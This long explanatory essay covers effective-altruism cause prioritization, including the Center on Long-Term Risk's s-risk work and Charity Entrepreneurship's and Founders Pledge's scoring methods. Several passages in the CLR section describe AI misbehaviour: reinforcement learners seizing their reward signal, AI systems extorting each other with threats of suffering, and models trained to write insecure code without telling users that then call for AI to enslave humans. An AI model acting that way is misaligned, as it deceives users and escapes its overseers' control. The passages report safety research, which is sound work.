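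Gloor wanted the institute to study "fail-safe" measures, which would limit suffering if people lost control of an AI. Researchers could start with the safety problems that might lead to the worst near misses, or give an AI a simple backup goal that takes over when its main goal fails a safety check. They could also work on the kinds of AI that would fail worst. He suspected that these include reinforcement learners, which are trained by reward. Such an AI might seize control of its reward signal and then have nearly all its resources left for defence, research and simulations, any of which could involve suffering minds. An AI built to make as many paperclips as possible would instead use those resources for paperclips. So an AI with a modest goal might cause more suffering than one with a boundless goal, although Gloor noted that the modest AI might also be easier to bargain with.

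He thought fail-safe measures were neglected, easier than getting everything right, and acceptable to almost everyone. But some could backfire. Sotala and Gloor warn that if an AI's backup goal were to reduce suffering, a rival could extort it by threatening to cause suffering. They also report a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, that an AI should never contain a complete description of human values, because a single sign error would make it pursue the opposite of everything people want.

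Fail-safe measures also need developers willing to install them. Gloor admitted that this would be harder in projects that take no safety precautions, which are the projects where people are most likely to lose control. In the paper's original subtitle, Gloor wrote that fail-safe measures "might be our top intervention". A later version reads only "In favor of 'fail-safe' measures".

### Compromise with people who have other values

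The last step of the chain requires work that other people can accept, and Tomasik defended this on grounds of self-interest. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), he imagines two movements racing to control the first human-level AI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

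However, the ecologists care more about diversity and large animals than about vast numbers of insects. The welfarists could offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik supposes that each side values this deal at 60, so both should take it.

The gain depends on diminishing returns. Suppose the two sides simply divide control of the future, and that a share *s* is worth 100 × √*s* to whoever holds it. Half is then worth about 71, more than the 50 each side can expect from racing. If value is proportional to the share, half is worth 50 and neither side gains. If value is 100 × *s*², half is worth only 25 and both sides prefer to race. Tomasik thought that agents of this last kind were probably rare.

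Under the square-root formula, the weaker party gains proportionally more from compromise. A movement with a 10% chance of winning can expect 10 from the race but gets about 32 from a 10% share, while its stronger rival goes from 90 to about 95. A small group that prioritizes reducing suffering therefore has good reason to seek compromise.

But either side could break the deal. Suppose a side that keeps racing in secret while the other stands down wins 80% of the time. In the table, the welfarists' payoff comes first.

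| | Ecologists keep the deal | Ecologists race |
|---|---|---|
| Welfarists keep the deal | 60, 60 | 20, 80 |
| Welfarists race | 80, 20 | 50, 50 |

The ecologists and the welfarists each do better by racing, whatever the other side does, so both race and get 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Tomasik agreed that the race for the first human-level AI is one too. But he replied that the rivals would meet many times along the way, and that successful players in repeated games tend to cooperate first and punish cheating. That strategy requires each side to see what the other is doing. Tomasik described bargains on Earth as verifiable, but a secret AI project could be hard to detect.

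Toby Ord had suggested in 2008 that charities for and against gun control could take part of the money they spend opposing each other and give it to a cause they both support. Tomasik acknowledged that he knew of no organization that had arranged this. He guessed that each side might think its own dollars are more effective, or that donors might give to show which side they're on.

### The paths to impact

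The institute applied these ideas in *Identifying Plausible Paths to Impact and their Strategic Implications*, an internal document from 2015 that it published in 2016. The institute wanted to list every broad way of reducing suffering before choosing what it would eventually do instead of research.

| Way of reducing suffering | Possible work | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Help in the short term | Humane fish slaughter, wild-animal welfare | Best if civilization will end soon, or if years of research fail to clarify the far future |
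| Change whether advanced AI arises | Persuade people to do less about extinction risks other than AI | Only if nothing less controversial is as good; preventing AI is ruled out |
| Change whether people control AI | Send money and talent to safety problems that bear on suffering | Others already work on control; making uncontrolled AI likelier is ruled out |
| Improve AI that people control | Spread concern for suffering and for artificial minds; reduce arms races | Valuable if control is likely, but slow |
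| Improve AI that people don't control | Fail-safe measures | Especially promising because neglected |

The institute decided two of these cases out of concern for other people's values. It would not try to prevent advanced AI or make it uncontrolled, even if it concluded that either would reduce suffering, because many people hope for a good future that depends on well-controlled AI.

The best use of resources also depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it comes soon, spreading values or improving international relations may achieve nothing because neither will have time to work. If it comes late, resources spent on emergency measures might have done more good elsewhere.

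The document gives no scores or probabilities, although the institute planned to weigh the options roughly in later papers. It shows which assumptions would favour each path, but not how far ahead fail-safe measures were. The institute did try to quantify one option in *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*. Its author called the inputs "noisy and arbitrary" and asked readers not to compare the result with ordinary figures for the cost of a healthy year of life.

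### Conflict between AI systems

The institute, renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, put cooperation and conflict involving advanced AI first in its plans for 2021, and malevolence second. The prisoner's dilemma above helps explain why. If two powerful AI systems fail to reach a deal, one may threaten to create suffering because the other aims to prevent it, and may then carry out the threat.

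Tobias Baumann proposed one early idea for preventing this, a surrogate goal, in an essay that Timelines dates to February 2018. An AI could adopt an extra aversion to something harmless, such as a particular kind of metal ball. An extortionist would then threaten to make those balls, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat.

The Center now studies a broader class of such devices. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) defines safe Pareto improvements as changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that leave everyone better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, suppose two AI systems must divide 100 units, both demand 60, and the resulting fight leaves each with 10. If they agree beforehand to take 35 each whenever their demands clash, each gets 25 more than it would from fighting, and they don't need to agree on what is fair.

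But such an agreement may also lead AIs to demand more. When a clash does less damage, an AI that would have asked for 50 may risk asking for 60, and clashes become more common. The Center lists this as one reason an AI might refuse such an agreement. DiGiovanni also worries that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, could make early commitments that rule these agreements out. The Center is drafting policies for AI companies to prevent this.

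The Center's other main agenda is studying how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models, since a spiteful AI might create suffering on purpose. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, its staff helped to show that training a model on one narrow bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many other areas. The researchers trained GPT-4o and other models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of these models then answered unrelated questions by saying that AI should enslave humans. Misaligned answers reached 50% in some cases.

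The Center's researchers also led work on a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction before use. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction asked for Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English without it, apparently because the instruction had already accounted for the Spanish. But similar instructions can still bring out the unwanted trait.

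The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) also describes unpublished experiments on whether models become spiteful when they train on games where one player's gain is always another's loss. The experiments are far removed from astronomical suffering, but unlike the essays of 2016, they can produce measured results.

This research was also meant to get the attention of people who could put safety measures into practice. The 2016 document had raised the question of why the builders of unsafe AI would bother with fail-safe measures. In *2025 Plans*, Taylor and Cook (2025) observed that many promising technical measures depend on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and other safety researchers. They wanted the Center to become a recognized leader in one area of research by the end of the year. The Center planned to add one to three empirical researchers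 in 2026 and sought $400,000 in donations to fund its expansion.

### Objections and replies

Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally may reject the chain at its first step. Sotala and Gloor reply that nearly all plausible moral views give some reason to prevent s-risks. They accept, though, that a classical utilitarian, who adds happiness and subtracts suffering, might tolerate astronomical suffering in exchange for even more happiness. They deliberately leave out moral intuitions that favour other priorities. Their survey is a good argument for spending something on s-risks, but it can't show that s-risks should come first.

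A factual argument for optimism also comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, who suggested that future civilizations might use some of their resources to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible. If both took the same amount of energy to produce, even a slight preference for kindness would leave more happiness than suffering overall. Sotala and Gloor concede that this makes a future with more suffering than happiness less likely, but even a mostly happy future could contain an astronomical amount of suffering.

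Some critics worry that a person who cared only about suffering would welcome human extinction. The institute answered by pointing to its commitment to cooperation, but that answer is only as strong as Tomasik's case for compromise. Gloor also valued flourishing and people's life goals, so he had a further reason to oppose extinction.

The scenarios can be compared to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward determines what one should do. Gloor replies that smarter-than-human AI and space colonization need no new physics, and that it would be surprising if either proved impossible. He defends the scenarios well, but donors also need some reason to think that a particular project would change them, and he offers much less support for that.

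Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the word "intelligence". Gloor defines it as the ability to achieve goals in general. Vinding thinks that people switch between this meaning and cognitive ability, which is only one of the things needed to achieve goals. A machine could be far better than people at mathematics without being able to take over the world. Calling it "superintelligent" makes the ability to take over the world seem to follow from the ability to do mathematics. Vinding wants more research on priorities before altruists settle on AI.

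Even if AI does dominate the future, altruists still have to decide what to do about it. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding criticizes people who go straight from that premise to technical safety research on sudden leaps in AI ability. Gloor avoids this mistake in his essay by leaving open whether narrow technical work or a broader strategy would be best. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding doubts that campaigning for a pause in AI development is the best way to reduce the worst risks, partly because people who stay in control could also produce horrific outcomes.

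Gloor argues that early work can help, citing the physicist Leó Szilárd, who lobbied for precautions around nuclear bombs well before anyone had built one. A donor can't judge from a single case how often such efforts succeed. The Center now also studies when an intervention would reliably reduce s-risks and when it might make them worse, a topic it calls strategic readiness. Mia Taylor, who led its research for part of 2025, left that August for another research group because she expected to do more good working on other long-term priorities.

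Jesse Clifton, executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk until January 2025, co-wrote a more fundamental challenge, *Bracketing Cluelessness*, which the Center lists among its 2025 publications. The paper considers donors who can't tell which option is better for the far future. Such donors may set aside the beings whose prospects they can't judge and decide based on the others. For example, a donor may have no idea whether bed nets or s-risk research would be better for minds living a million years from now, but be fairly sure that nets are better for children in areas with malaria today, so under this rule the donor would buy nets.

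A drawback of the rule is that it can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. The authors argue that a version of the rule for sequences of choices stops anyone from exploiting this to leave the donor worse off. They conclude that their approach favours helping beings in the near term, whereas the institute had come to focus on AI by considering the far future.

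## Charity Entrepreneurship: ranking ideas with weighted factor models

Donors who decide to help people and animals alive today sometimes find that the right charity doesn't exist yet. Charity Entrepreneurship, called Ambitious Impact since 2024, tries to fill such gaps. Its researchers pick ideas for new charities, and its incubation programme then recruits founders, pairs them up, trains them and helps them get a first grant. Savoie put the average grant at £100,000 in September 2025 (*AMA with Ambitious Impact’s Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie*).

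### From hundreds of ideas to a handful

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Idea Sort Report* describes how the 2020 round began with over 1,000 ideas in four cause areas. The researchers cut these to about a hundred, ranking ideas inside each area but never between areas. Later rounds started with fewer ideas. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2023-2024* sets out the plan for a single cause area:

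| Stage | Ideas left | Staff hours | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | 150–400 | 50 | Ask experts and organizations, read widely, drop obviously weak ideas |
| Quick scoring | About 50 | 120 | Two researchers rate each idea independently, taking 2–12 minutes each |
| Sorting | About 15 | 130 | Per idea: 40 minutes on evidence, 15 on ways the charity could fail, 30 on a rough cost-effectiveness model |
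| Interviews | About 10 | 150 | Talk to at least one expert per idea, and spend 90 minutes on each serious doubt |
| Deep reports | 2–4 | 700–900 | Review the evidence, model cost-effectiveness in detail, compare countries, hold a final meeting |
| Writing up | 2–4 | 5–30 | Polish the reports and advise the founders |

More than three-fifths of the hours go to the last ten or so ideas. Most ideas drop out at quick scoring, after two people have each spent a few minutes on them, so the process is much better at correcting early scores that are too high than ones that are too low.

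In late 2022 and early 2023, four staff members and several research fellows at Charity Entrepreneurship spent six months narrowing down over 300 ideas. Their benchmark was GiveWell's top recommendations, which they put at ten times the value of giving people cash, or about $100 per disability-adjusted life year (a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death). A round in the first half of 2025 covered global health and climate projects that also help people or animals. Ambitious Impact's *Introducing our newest charity recommendations* (2025) lists five resulting ideas, including training brick kiln owners to cut emissions and persuading supermarkets to get 60% of the protein they sell from plants.

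The researchers treat what experts tell them as secondary evidence. After hundreds of interviews, Ambitious Impact warns in its training guide that many experts won't give a number for a charity's chance of success and tend to favour approaches they have worked on themselves. This preference is awkward for an organization looking for approaches nobody has tried.

The team makes the final choice by applying five tests in order of priority. First, an idea should clearly beat a benchmark, which for global health policy means being five times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation and similar charities. It should then have good evidence behind it, have few ways to fail, add variety to the list, and, lastly, have the highest expected value.

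### How the model works

A weighted factor model is a scoring table that rates each option on several criteria and combines the ratings using fixed weights. A researcher builds one in six steps:

1. **Choose the criteria.** They should bear on how much good an option would do, and the options should differ on them.
2. **Fix the weights.** Each criterion gets a share of 100%, according to its importance.
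3. **Score the options.** The researcher rates each one from 0 to 10, for example, or converts measurements in different units to a common scale.
4. **Multiply and add.** An option's total is the sum of each score times its weight.
5. **Rank the totals.**
6. **Check sensitivity.** The researcher changes the weights and the doubtful scores to find out whether the order changes.

Consider two invented charity ideas:

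| | Cost-effectiveness | Evidence | Feasibility | Total with weights of 40, 30 and 30% | Total with weights of 60, 20 and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 9 | 3 | 4 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Idea B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

With the first set of weights, idea A gets 0.4 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.7 and loses to B. With the second set, A wins. If the other two criteria split the remaining weight equally, the ideas tie when cost-effectiveness has half the weight. Under the first set of weights, raising A's evidence score from 3 to 5 would also produce a tie.

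When criteria come in different units, such as dollars and numbers of people, Ambitious Impact converts each measurement to a z-score:

**z = (value − average of all options) ÷ standard deviation**

An average option gets a z-score of 0, and one a standard deviation better than average gets 1. The organization now uses weighted factor models mainly to choose countries for a new charity. It often caps z-scores at 2 and −2 so that India and China don't top every list because of their populations. It may also use the logarithm of a country's population, since a small charity in India will never reach most of the country. If a figure is missing, the researcher can enter a z-score of 0, which treats the country as average.

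### Where the scores mislead

A bounded scale can understate very large differences between ideas. Suppose one idea does a thousand times as much good per dollar as another. On a scale from 0 to 10, their cost-effectiveness scores can differ by at most ten points, which is four points of the total if cost-effectiveness has a weight of 40%. If evidence and feasibility share the other 60%, the weaker idea ranks higher when it scores seven points more on both, which would make no sense to anyone who believed the thousandfold figure.

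Adding scores is also wrong when failure on one factor would make an idea worthless. Under the first set of weights, an idea that scores 10 for cost-effectiveness, 10 for evidence and 0 for feasibility totals 7, beating both A and B, even though a charity that can't operate does no good. Evaluators should multiply such factors instead, as Founders Pledge does.

Criteria can also overlap. With equal weights on the three criteria, B beats A by 6.3 to 5.3. If the researcher adds a fourth criterion, scale, that measures much the same thing as cost-effectiveness, and A again scores 9 and B scores 6, the two ideas tie. The addition in effect raises the weight on cost-effectiveness from a third to a half. The questionnaire in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model*, from 2019–20, has some of this overlap. It puts existing cost-effectiveness estimates under "strength of the idea" and the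 probability of success under "execution difficulty", but a good cost-effectiveness estimate already includes the probability of success.

Converting to z-scores solves the problem of units but can exaggerate small differences. Ambitious Impact's training guide illustrates the method with a researcher choosing a holiday novel. Readers' ratings count for 30%, the researcher's appetite for the book for 40%, and length and lightness for 15% each. Zadie Smith's *White Teeth* wins with 0.09, Iain Reid's *Foe* gets 0.04, and Julia Quinn's *The Duke and I* comes last with −0.12. The ratings run only from 3.72 to 3.81 out of five, while appetite runs from 3 to 5, yet after standardizing, the gap in ratings counts for almost as much per point of weight as the gap in appetite.

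Removing the losing book from the list reverses the order of the other two. With only two options left, the better one on each criterion scores 0.71 and the worse one −0.71, however close they are. *Foe* is ahead on appetite and lightness, which together have 55% of the weight, so it now beats *White Teeth*. A charity idea could likewise win or lose because of a third idea that nobody would have chosen.

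Finally, people can pick weights to get the answer they want. Anyone who already likes idea A only has to argue that cost-effectiveness deserves a 60% weight. Charity Entrepreneurship guarded against this in its 2019–20 model by setting the questions and weights in advance. In its later training guide, researchers add the weights after collecting the data, when they can often tell which countries a given choice of weights will favour.

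The organization acknowledged several weaknesses in this method. It thought fixed weights could give a factor too much influence over ideas where that factor hardly mattered, and that turning judgments into numbers could make them look more objective than they were. Few others used such models so formally, and the organization worried that there might be a good reason for this that it hadn't discovered.

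### Protection against one fragile estimate

Charity Entrepreneurship used weighted factor models partly because they limit the damage a single bad number can do. A project that might help a billion insects, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, would help 100,000 insects in expectation, which could put it at the top of a list. But nobody can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 10 million, and at the lower figure the project would help only 100 insects in expectation. In a weighted factor model, the billion insects can give the project full marks for scale but can't raise its other scores. The organization called this "sandboxing" the number.

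The model's cap protects against a thousandfold error but also hides a real thousandfold difference, so the case for the model depends on which is more common. Among health projects that have already passed several rounds of checking, a huge apparent advantage is probably a mistake, and a cap does little harm. The cap is much harder to defend when researchers compare a proven health programme with work on extinction risk, because the case for working on extinction risk rests largely on its enormous stakes.

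The model also has researchers answer the same questions about every idea, so they are less likely to overlook a problem in one idea that they noticed in another. They can combine a hard figure, such as the number of people with measles, with a judgment about how difficult it would be to start a charity in India. They can also see which score put an idea ahead and argue about that score.

Charity Entrepreneurship always combined the weighted factor model with other methods. In 2019–20, each leading idea got an 80-hour report, with 20 hours for each of four methods: the weighted factor model, a cost-effectiveness analysis, expert views, and informed consideration. In informed consideration, the researcher followed whatever questions seemed most important, and Charity Entrepreneurship then asked for an intuitive estimate of the idea's promise. The weighted factor model generally made up between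 a quarter and a half of the weight in the final decision.

The weighted factor model has since come to play a smaller role at the end of the process. Ambitious Impact now advises researchers to use a plain table, without weights or totals, when they have few options or when a single number would lose valuable information. The team makes its own final choice by writing its findings in such a table and discussing them. The ideas that founders receive are therefore not necessarily those with the highest totals, and most of the faults above affect earlier decisions about which ideas and countries to examine more closely.

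*Cause Plurality vs Cause Prioritization* also defends using several tools to compare whole causes. It argues that changing a single number in a cost-effectiveness estimate may change which cause the estimate favours, and that surveying different experts may also produce a different favourite. It concludes that a robust consensus on the single best cause is almost impossible. However, agreement between methods is reassuring only if they don't share the same mistakes. If one researcher uses the same studies and expert interviews to fill in all four parts of a report, the parts may well agree for that reason.

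### The charities and their results

Most of the charities work on global health and development or animal welfare. According to the EA Forum, the organization has also covered biosecurity and "EA meta" (projects that support effective altruism), and has incubated charities focused on climate change and subjective wellbeing. Charities from the programme include the Shrimp Welfare Project, which gets companies to commit to better treatment of farmed shrimp, and Lead Research for Action. The February 2026 recommendations included mobile contraceptive clinics and digital mental health care.

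Ambitious Impact counts more than 50 charities, which have raised about $68 million and reached 75 million people. That is under a dollar per person, but reaching someone can mean very different things, and the figure doesn't show how much anyone benefited. Williamson and Farestvedt (2025) report in *Charity Entrepreneurship is bottlenecked by a lack of great animal founders* that the animal charities have improved the lives of over a billion animals. That figure doesn't show how much each animal benefited either, since a small improvement for a shrimp counts as one life improved.

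The organization also reports that its strongest charities are 20 to 30 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. If GiveWell's top charities are ten times as cost-effective as cash, as the team assumed in 2022–23, the new charities are two to three times as cost-effective as GiveWell's. That would be an excellent result, but less than the fivefold advantage the team looks for in health policy ideas. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and cover different kinds of charity.

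Donors should expect some shortfall. The researchers choose the few ideas that look best from hundreds of uncertain estimates, and the chosen ideas are disproportionately those with errors in their favour. The training guide describes this effect in published studies, where it is called the "winner's curse", and it applies equally to a list of charity ideas.

Checking the forecasts against results is difficult when the forecasting method keeps changing. A reader who reviewed eleven of the organization's cost-effectiveness analyses found that its researchers had calculated the probability of success in three different ways. The research director of Ambitious Impact replied that the team took a pragmatic approach to modelling and cared less about comparability across years. That is reasonable for a team choosing among this year's ideas, but it makes it harder to tell whether the team's estimates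 are improving.

The charities themselves wrote the updates in Ambitious Impact's *Impact Review*, but there is some outside scrutiny. Ambitious Impact says that GiveWell, Coefficient Giving, Founders Pledge and Rethink Priorities have recognized charities from its portfolio. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing the Animal Charities Under Evaluation in 2025* (2025) lists the Shrimp Welfare Project among ten charities chosen for a full evaluation, which shows that it looked promising to outsiders but is not a verdict on its work. Outside evaluators take most interest in the successes. To judge the research process as a whole, a donor would need to compare the original forecasts with results for all fifty charities, including any that closed or achieved little.

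### AI risk and other causes with little direct evidence

Charity Entrepreneurship expected weighted factor models to be most useful where many factors matter and hard data are scarce. In 2019–20, it spent an extra two hours applying the model to each animal welfare idea, and used other methods for the remaining causes at that stage. Animal welfare is therefore a fair test of how well the method works when evidence is scarce.

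Scoring an animal charity for cost-effectiveness still requires some measure of suffering. The organization uses suffering-adjusted days, which convert pains of different intensities and in different species into one unit. Ambitious Impact's *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)* reports that it revised the conversion in June 2026. One reader calculated that the new figures made excruciating pain, such as severe burns over much of the body, 48 times as intense as "hurtful" pain. Sixteen hours of hurtful pain would then be as bad as twenty minutes of excruciating pain, but the reader thought practically everyone would prefer the sixteen hours.

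Morgan Fairless, who wrote the update, doubted that more research would ever settle the conversion and preferred to spend money on measuring how much pain animals suffer on different kinds of farm. The reader replied that the conversion can change decisions, because a higher value for excruciating pain favours charities that improve slaughter over those that improve the rest of an animal's life. A weighted factor model can limit how much this value affects the total score, but it doesn't make the value more accurate.

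Ambitious Impact has since changed how it handles animal ideas. Its February 2027 programme is the first for animals only, and founders will no longer receive a narrowly specified idea. According to the EA Forum, the research team is reviewing over 100 "frontier problems" that funders and industry want solved but nobody has built a solution for. Founders will choose a problem and then have three months after the programme to explore it and settle on an approach. This moves much of the judgment from a scoring table to people who can test ideas in the field, which seems sensible when most of the scores would be guesses.

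The organization has decided to support other groups working on AI risk rather than launch AI safety charities itself. In a 2026 comment, Alexander, a member of its leadership team, responded to people who say it would switch to incubating AI safety organizations if it took AI seriously. He said it has "close to zero institutional knowledge" of AI safety and would have to relearn everything it has learned so far. It is beginning to work closely with Catalyze, an AI safety incubator whose staff went through the organization's programmes and work in its London office. It also plans to advise other new incubators and publish more of what it knows about starting charities.

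Alexander's reason is about what his organization is good at, and is compatible with AI risk being the world's most important problem. He accepted that it would not persuade people who think almost everyone should work on AI. Some of the organization's work involves AI in other ways. Training for Good, which it incubated, later ran two AI-related fellowships, though it didn't begin with that focus. The 2026 research on economic growth includes AI as a tool for development in poorer countries, a separate subject from the dangers of advanced AI.

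The organization did not use a weighted factor model to reach this position, because it chooses its cause areas first and scores ideas afterwards. *Doing Prioritization Better* estimates that the organization has about four full-time staff working on what the paper classes as within-cause work, against 0.1 to 0.2 on comparing causes. If its researchers put an AI safety idea in the same table as A and B, it might score 10 for cost-effectiveness, 2 for evidence and 3 for feasibility. Under the first set of weights, it would total 5.5 and come last, whether the researchers thought it ten times or ten million times as valuable as the alternatives.

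They could write fairer criteria for AI, for example by giving credit for good theoretical arguments where no trial is possible. The model might then be useful for sorting a long list of AI safety projects, as it was for animal charities. But z-scores only measure how far an option is from the average of its own list. If the best AI project and the best malaria project each scored 1.5 on separate lists, a donor still wouldn't know which to fund.

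## Founders Pledge: comparing options by impact multipliers

Founders Pledge's researchers also rate funding options on a list of attributes, but they multiply the ratings, whereas Charity Entrepreneurship adds them. They developed this method for climate change, where they think nobody can estimate a project's cost-effectiveness with any precision. An impact multiplier is the factor by which one feature of a funding option raises its expected impact relative to a comparison option. For example, if lobbying does ten times as much good per dollar as planting trees, it has a multiplier of ten.

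### Why ratios are easier to know

*How We Think about Expected Impact in Climate Philanthropy* (Ackva, Phelan and colleagues, 2023) divides the path from a donation to lower emissions into four uncertain steps. Suppose a donor pays a charity to lobby for government support of a new clean technology. Another donor might have paid anyway, so the chance that the gift made a difference could be 20% or 60%, a threefold uncertainty. The lobbying may change policy a lot or hardly at all, officials may carry out the policy well or badly, and the technology may spread around the world or stay in one country. Ackva and colleagues think each of these three steps is uncertain by at least a factor of ten, which makes the combined uncertainty at least 3,000-fold (3 × 10 × 10 × 10).

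Researchers can run a trial to find out how well bed nets work, but the effects of climate advocacy take decades to appear, and donors have to choose long before then.

However, donors only need to know which charity is better. Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh (2021), in *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*, point out that people know a motorcycle is more dangerous than a car without knowing their own chance of dying in either. Let S stand for everything that affects two charities equally, such as how much lobbying usually achieves, and let a and b stand for the charities' own qualities. Then:

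**impact of B ÷ impact of A = (S × b) ÷ (S × a) = b ÷ a**

S cancels, however uncertain it is. If b is five times a, B is five times better whether S is 1 or 100.

This only works if S is the same for both charities. Lobbying for geothermal power in Washington may succeed or fail for different reasons from lobbying for carbon removal in Brussels. Suppose each charity has its own independent S, with a 90% range from 1 to 100 and a bell-curve distribution on a logarithmic scale. B is then better only about 79% of the time, despite its fivefold advantage in quality.

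### Where the multipliers come from

**Neglect.** Money is more likely to make a difference where few others give. To find such places, Ackva and colleagues compared foundations' grants with forecasts of emissions. In 2021, the United States and Europe were getting about 45% of foundations' climate money, but the researchers estimated that the two regions would produce at most 15% of future emissions. Industry was getting about 2% of the money. The researchers judged that moving from a crowded area to a neglected one could easily raise the chance of making a difference tenfold or more.

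The data behind this judgment are incomplete, since foundations had supplied only 20–40% of climate giving. An idea may also lack funding because it is bad. The researchers therefore look for a bias that would explain the lack of funding, such as many environmentalists' dislike of nuclear power, and check whether experts consider the technology important.

**Advocacy.** Philanthropists were spending about $10 billion a year on climate, and the public sector about $1 trillion, so shifting 1% of public spending would move as much money as all climate philanthropy combined. This hundredfold ratio doesn't measure how much public money a lobbyist can move. In their 2023 model, Ackva and colleagues use a much lower multiplier for advocacy, between 5 and 20.

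German solar subsidies in the 2000s barely reduced German emissions, but they helped make solar panels cheap everywhere. The 2021 guide therefore compares each region's share of clean-energy innovation capacity, measured by research spending, with its share of this century's emissions. The United States has 35% of the capacity and 12% of the emissions, a ratio of 2.9. The ratio is 0.5 for the world outside the United States, the European Union and China.

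The authors also estimated the effect of an American tax credit for carbon capture that the Clean Air Task Force had promoted. They assumed a 5% chance that the group had been essential to getting the credit two years earlier, and a 50% chance that the credit would have no effect. Counting only American emissions, each tonne avoided cost $1.63. They then assumed that the cost of carbon capture falls by 10% whenever capacity doubles, so the growth due to the credit could halve that cost by 2030, after about six and a half doublings. If cheaper equipment led to a modest increase in use worldwide, each tonne avoided cost $0.11. Including the global effect therefore reduced the estimated cost per tonne by a factor of about 15. The authors called the estimate "clearly wrong" but thought it was much more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

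**Value in the worst futures.** A tonne of carbon does more harm in a hotter world, and the world is more likely to get very hot if popular solutions such as wind and solar power disappoint. The guide illustrates this with invented probabilities:

| | 3 degrees of warming | 6 degrees of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream technologies succeed | 40% | 10% |
| Mainstream technologies fail | 10% | 40% |

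Suppose a tonne does 1 unit of damage in the cooler world and 12 in the hotter one. A backup technology that saves a tonne only when mainstream technologies fail is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 12 = 4.9. One that saves a tonne only when they succeed is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 1.6, so the backup has a multiplier of about 3 relative to the other. If temperature were independent of whether mainstream technologies succeeded, all four probabilities would be 25% and the two technologies would be equally valuable. Founders Pledge calls the backup's quality "hedginess" and admits that its estimates of hedginess are preliminary.

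The guide also includes several smaller multipliers. For helping a promising organization grow, it suggests a factor of 5–10, then divides by 2–4 because small organizations may fail and delayed work may come too late, leaving a multiplier between 1.25 and 5.

### Carbon removal against geothermal power

In their 2023 paper, Ackva and colleagues compare two hypothetical organizations. Organization A campaigns in Europe for machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, and Organization B supports American work on superhot rock geothermal power.

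| Attribute | Organization A | Organization B | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses advocacy | Yes | Yes | Cancels |
| Works through innovation | Yes | Yes | Cancels |
| Technology | Direct air capture | Superhot rock geothermal | B better in over 90% of simulations |
| Region's innovation capacity | High | High, but politics less stable | About even |
| Hedginess | 20th–40th percentile | 60th–80th percentile | Favours B |
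| Strength of the organization | Similar | Similar | About even |
| Chance that funding makes a difference | Slightly lower | Slightly higher | Slightly favours B |

A computer draws a value for each uncertain factor, multiplies the factors for each organization, and repeats this many times. B's average score is 123 and A's is 3.7, so B looks about 33 times better (the reported figure is 40). B scores higher than A in 91% of the simulations.

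The paper presents this as a fairly confident conclusion from many weak pieces of evidence, but in this example most of the confidence comes from one piece. The technology attribute alone puts B ahead over 90% of the time, so the other six attributes hardly change how often it wins. If the model of geothermal costs is wrong, the conclusion probably is too. Rare, very high scores also raise B's average a good deal.

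Founders Pledge uses a related program to choose sets of grants. The program lists every combination the budget allows, ranks them by expected impact, and identifies the uncertainties that could change the ranking. In one demonstration, the researchers were choosing between two sets that differed partly in whether they funded work to introduce new policy ideas. Learning more about the value of that work mattered about ten times as much as learning more about particular technologies, so the researchers would study the policy work first.

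### Correlation and double counting

Suppose a project has three multipliers, each with a median of 3 and a 90% range from 1 to 9. The median of their product is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The product's uncertainty depends on how the three multipliers are related.

If the errors in the multipliers are independent, they partly offset each other, because one multiplier will often be too high when another is too low. On a logarithmic scale, the spread of the product then grows with the square root of the number of multipliers. Each of the three multipliers could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, so the product could be off by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, which gives a 90% range of about 4 to 181.

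If the multipliers are perfectly correlated, all three are low together or high together, and the range is 1 to 729. This could happen if they shared a common cause. For instance, a government that cares about climate change might make lobbying more effective, fund more innovation and keep its policies in place for longer. The median is still 27, but the average rises from about 53 to about 201 because the highest outcomes are so much higher. A donor who maximizes expected value would find the project nearly four times as attractive only because its uncertainties are correlated.

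Founders Pledge's 3,000-fold uncertainty is the ratio between the result if all four steps go well and the result if all four go badly. If the steps are independent, as the authors assume, and each range covers 90% of the possibilities, the 90% range for the whole path spans a factor of only about 63. But the authors think some steps are more uncertain than their figures suggest.

Double counting is a different error, and it also changes the median. Suppose a project gets a multiplier of 3 because few donors support it, another 3 because donors avoid risky projects, and a third 3 because donors are impatient. If all three describe the same shortage of money, the right multiplier is 3, and multiplying them to get 27 makes the estimate nine times too high. This is a real risk because Ackva and colleagues describe tolerance for risk and patience as corollaries of neglect, and one of their reasons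 for favouring advocacy is that donors probably underfund it. They warn readers not to multiply everything together, and they left most of the figures out of the 2021 guide to avoid false precision. Founders Pledge's later software lets researchers specify correlations, but they still have to notice when two multipliers describe the same thing.

### The Climate Fund

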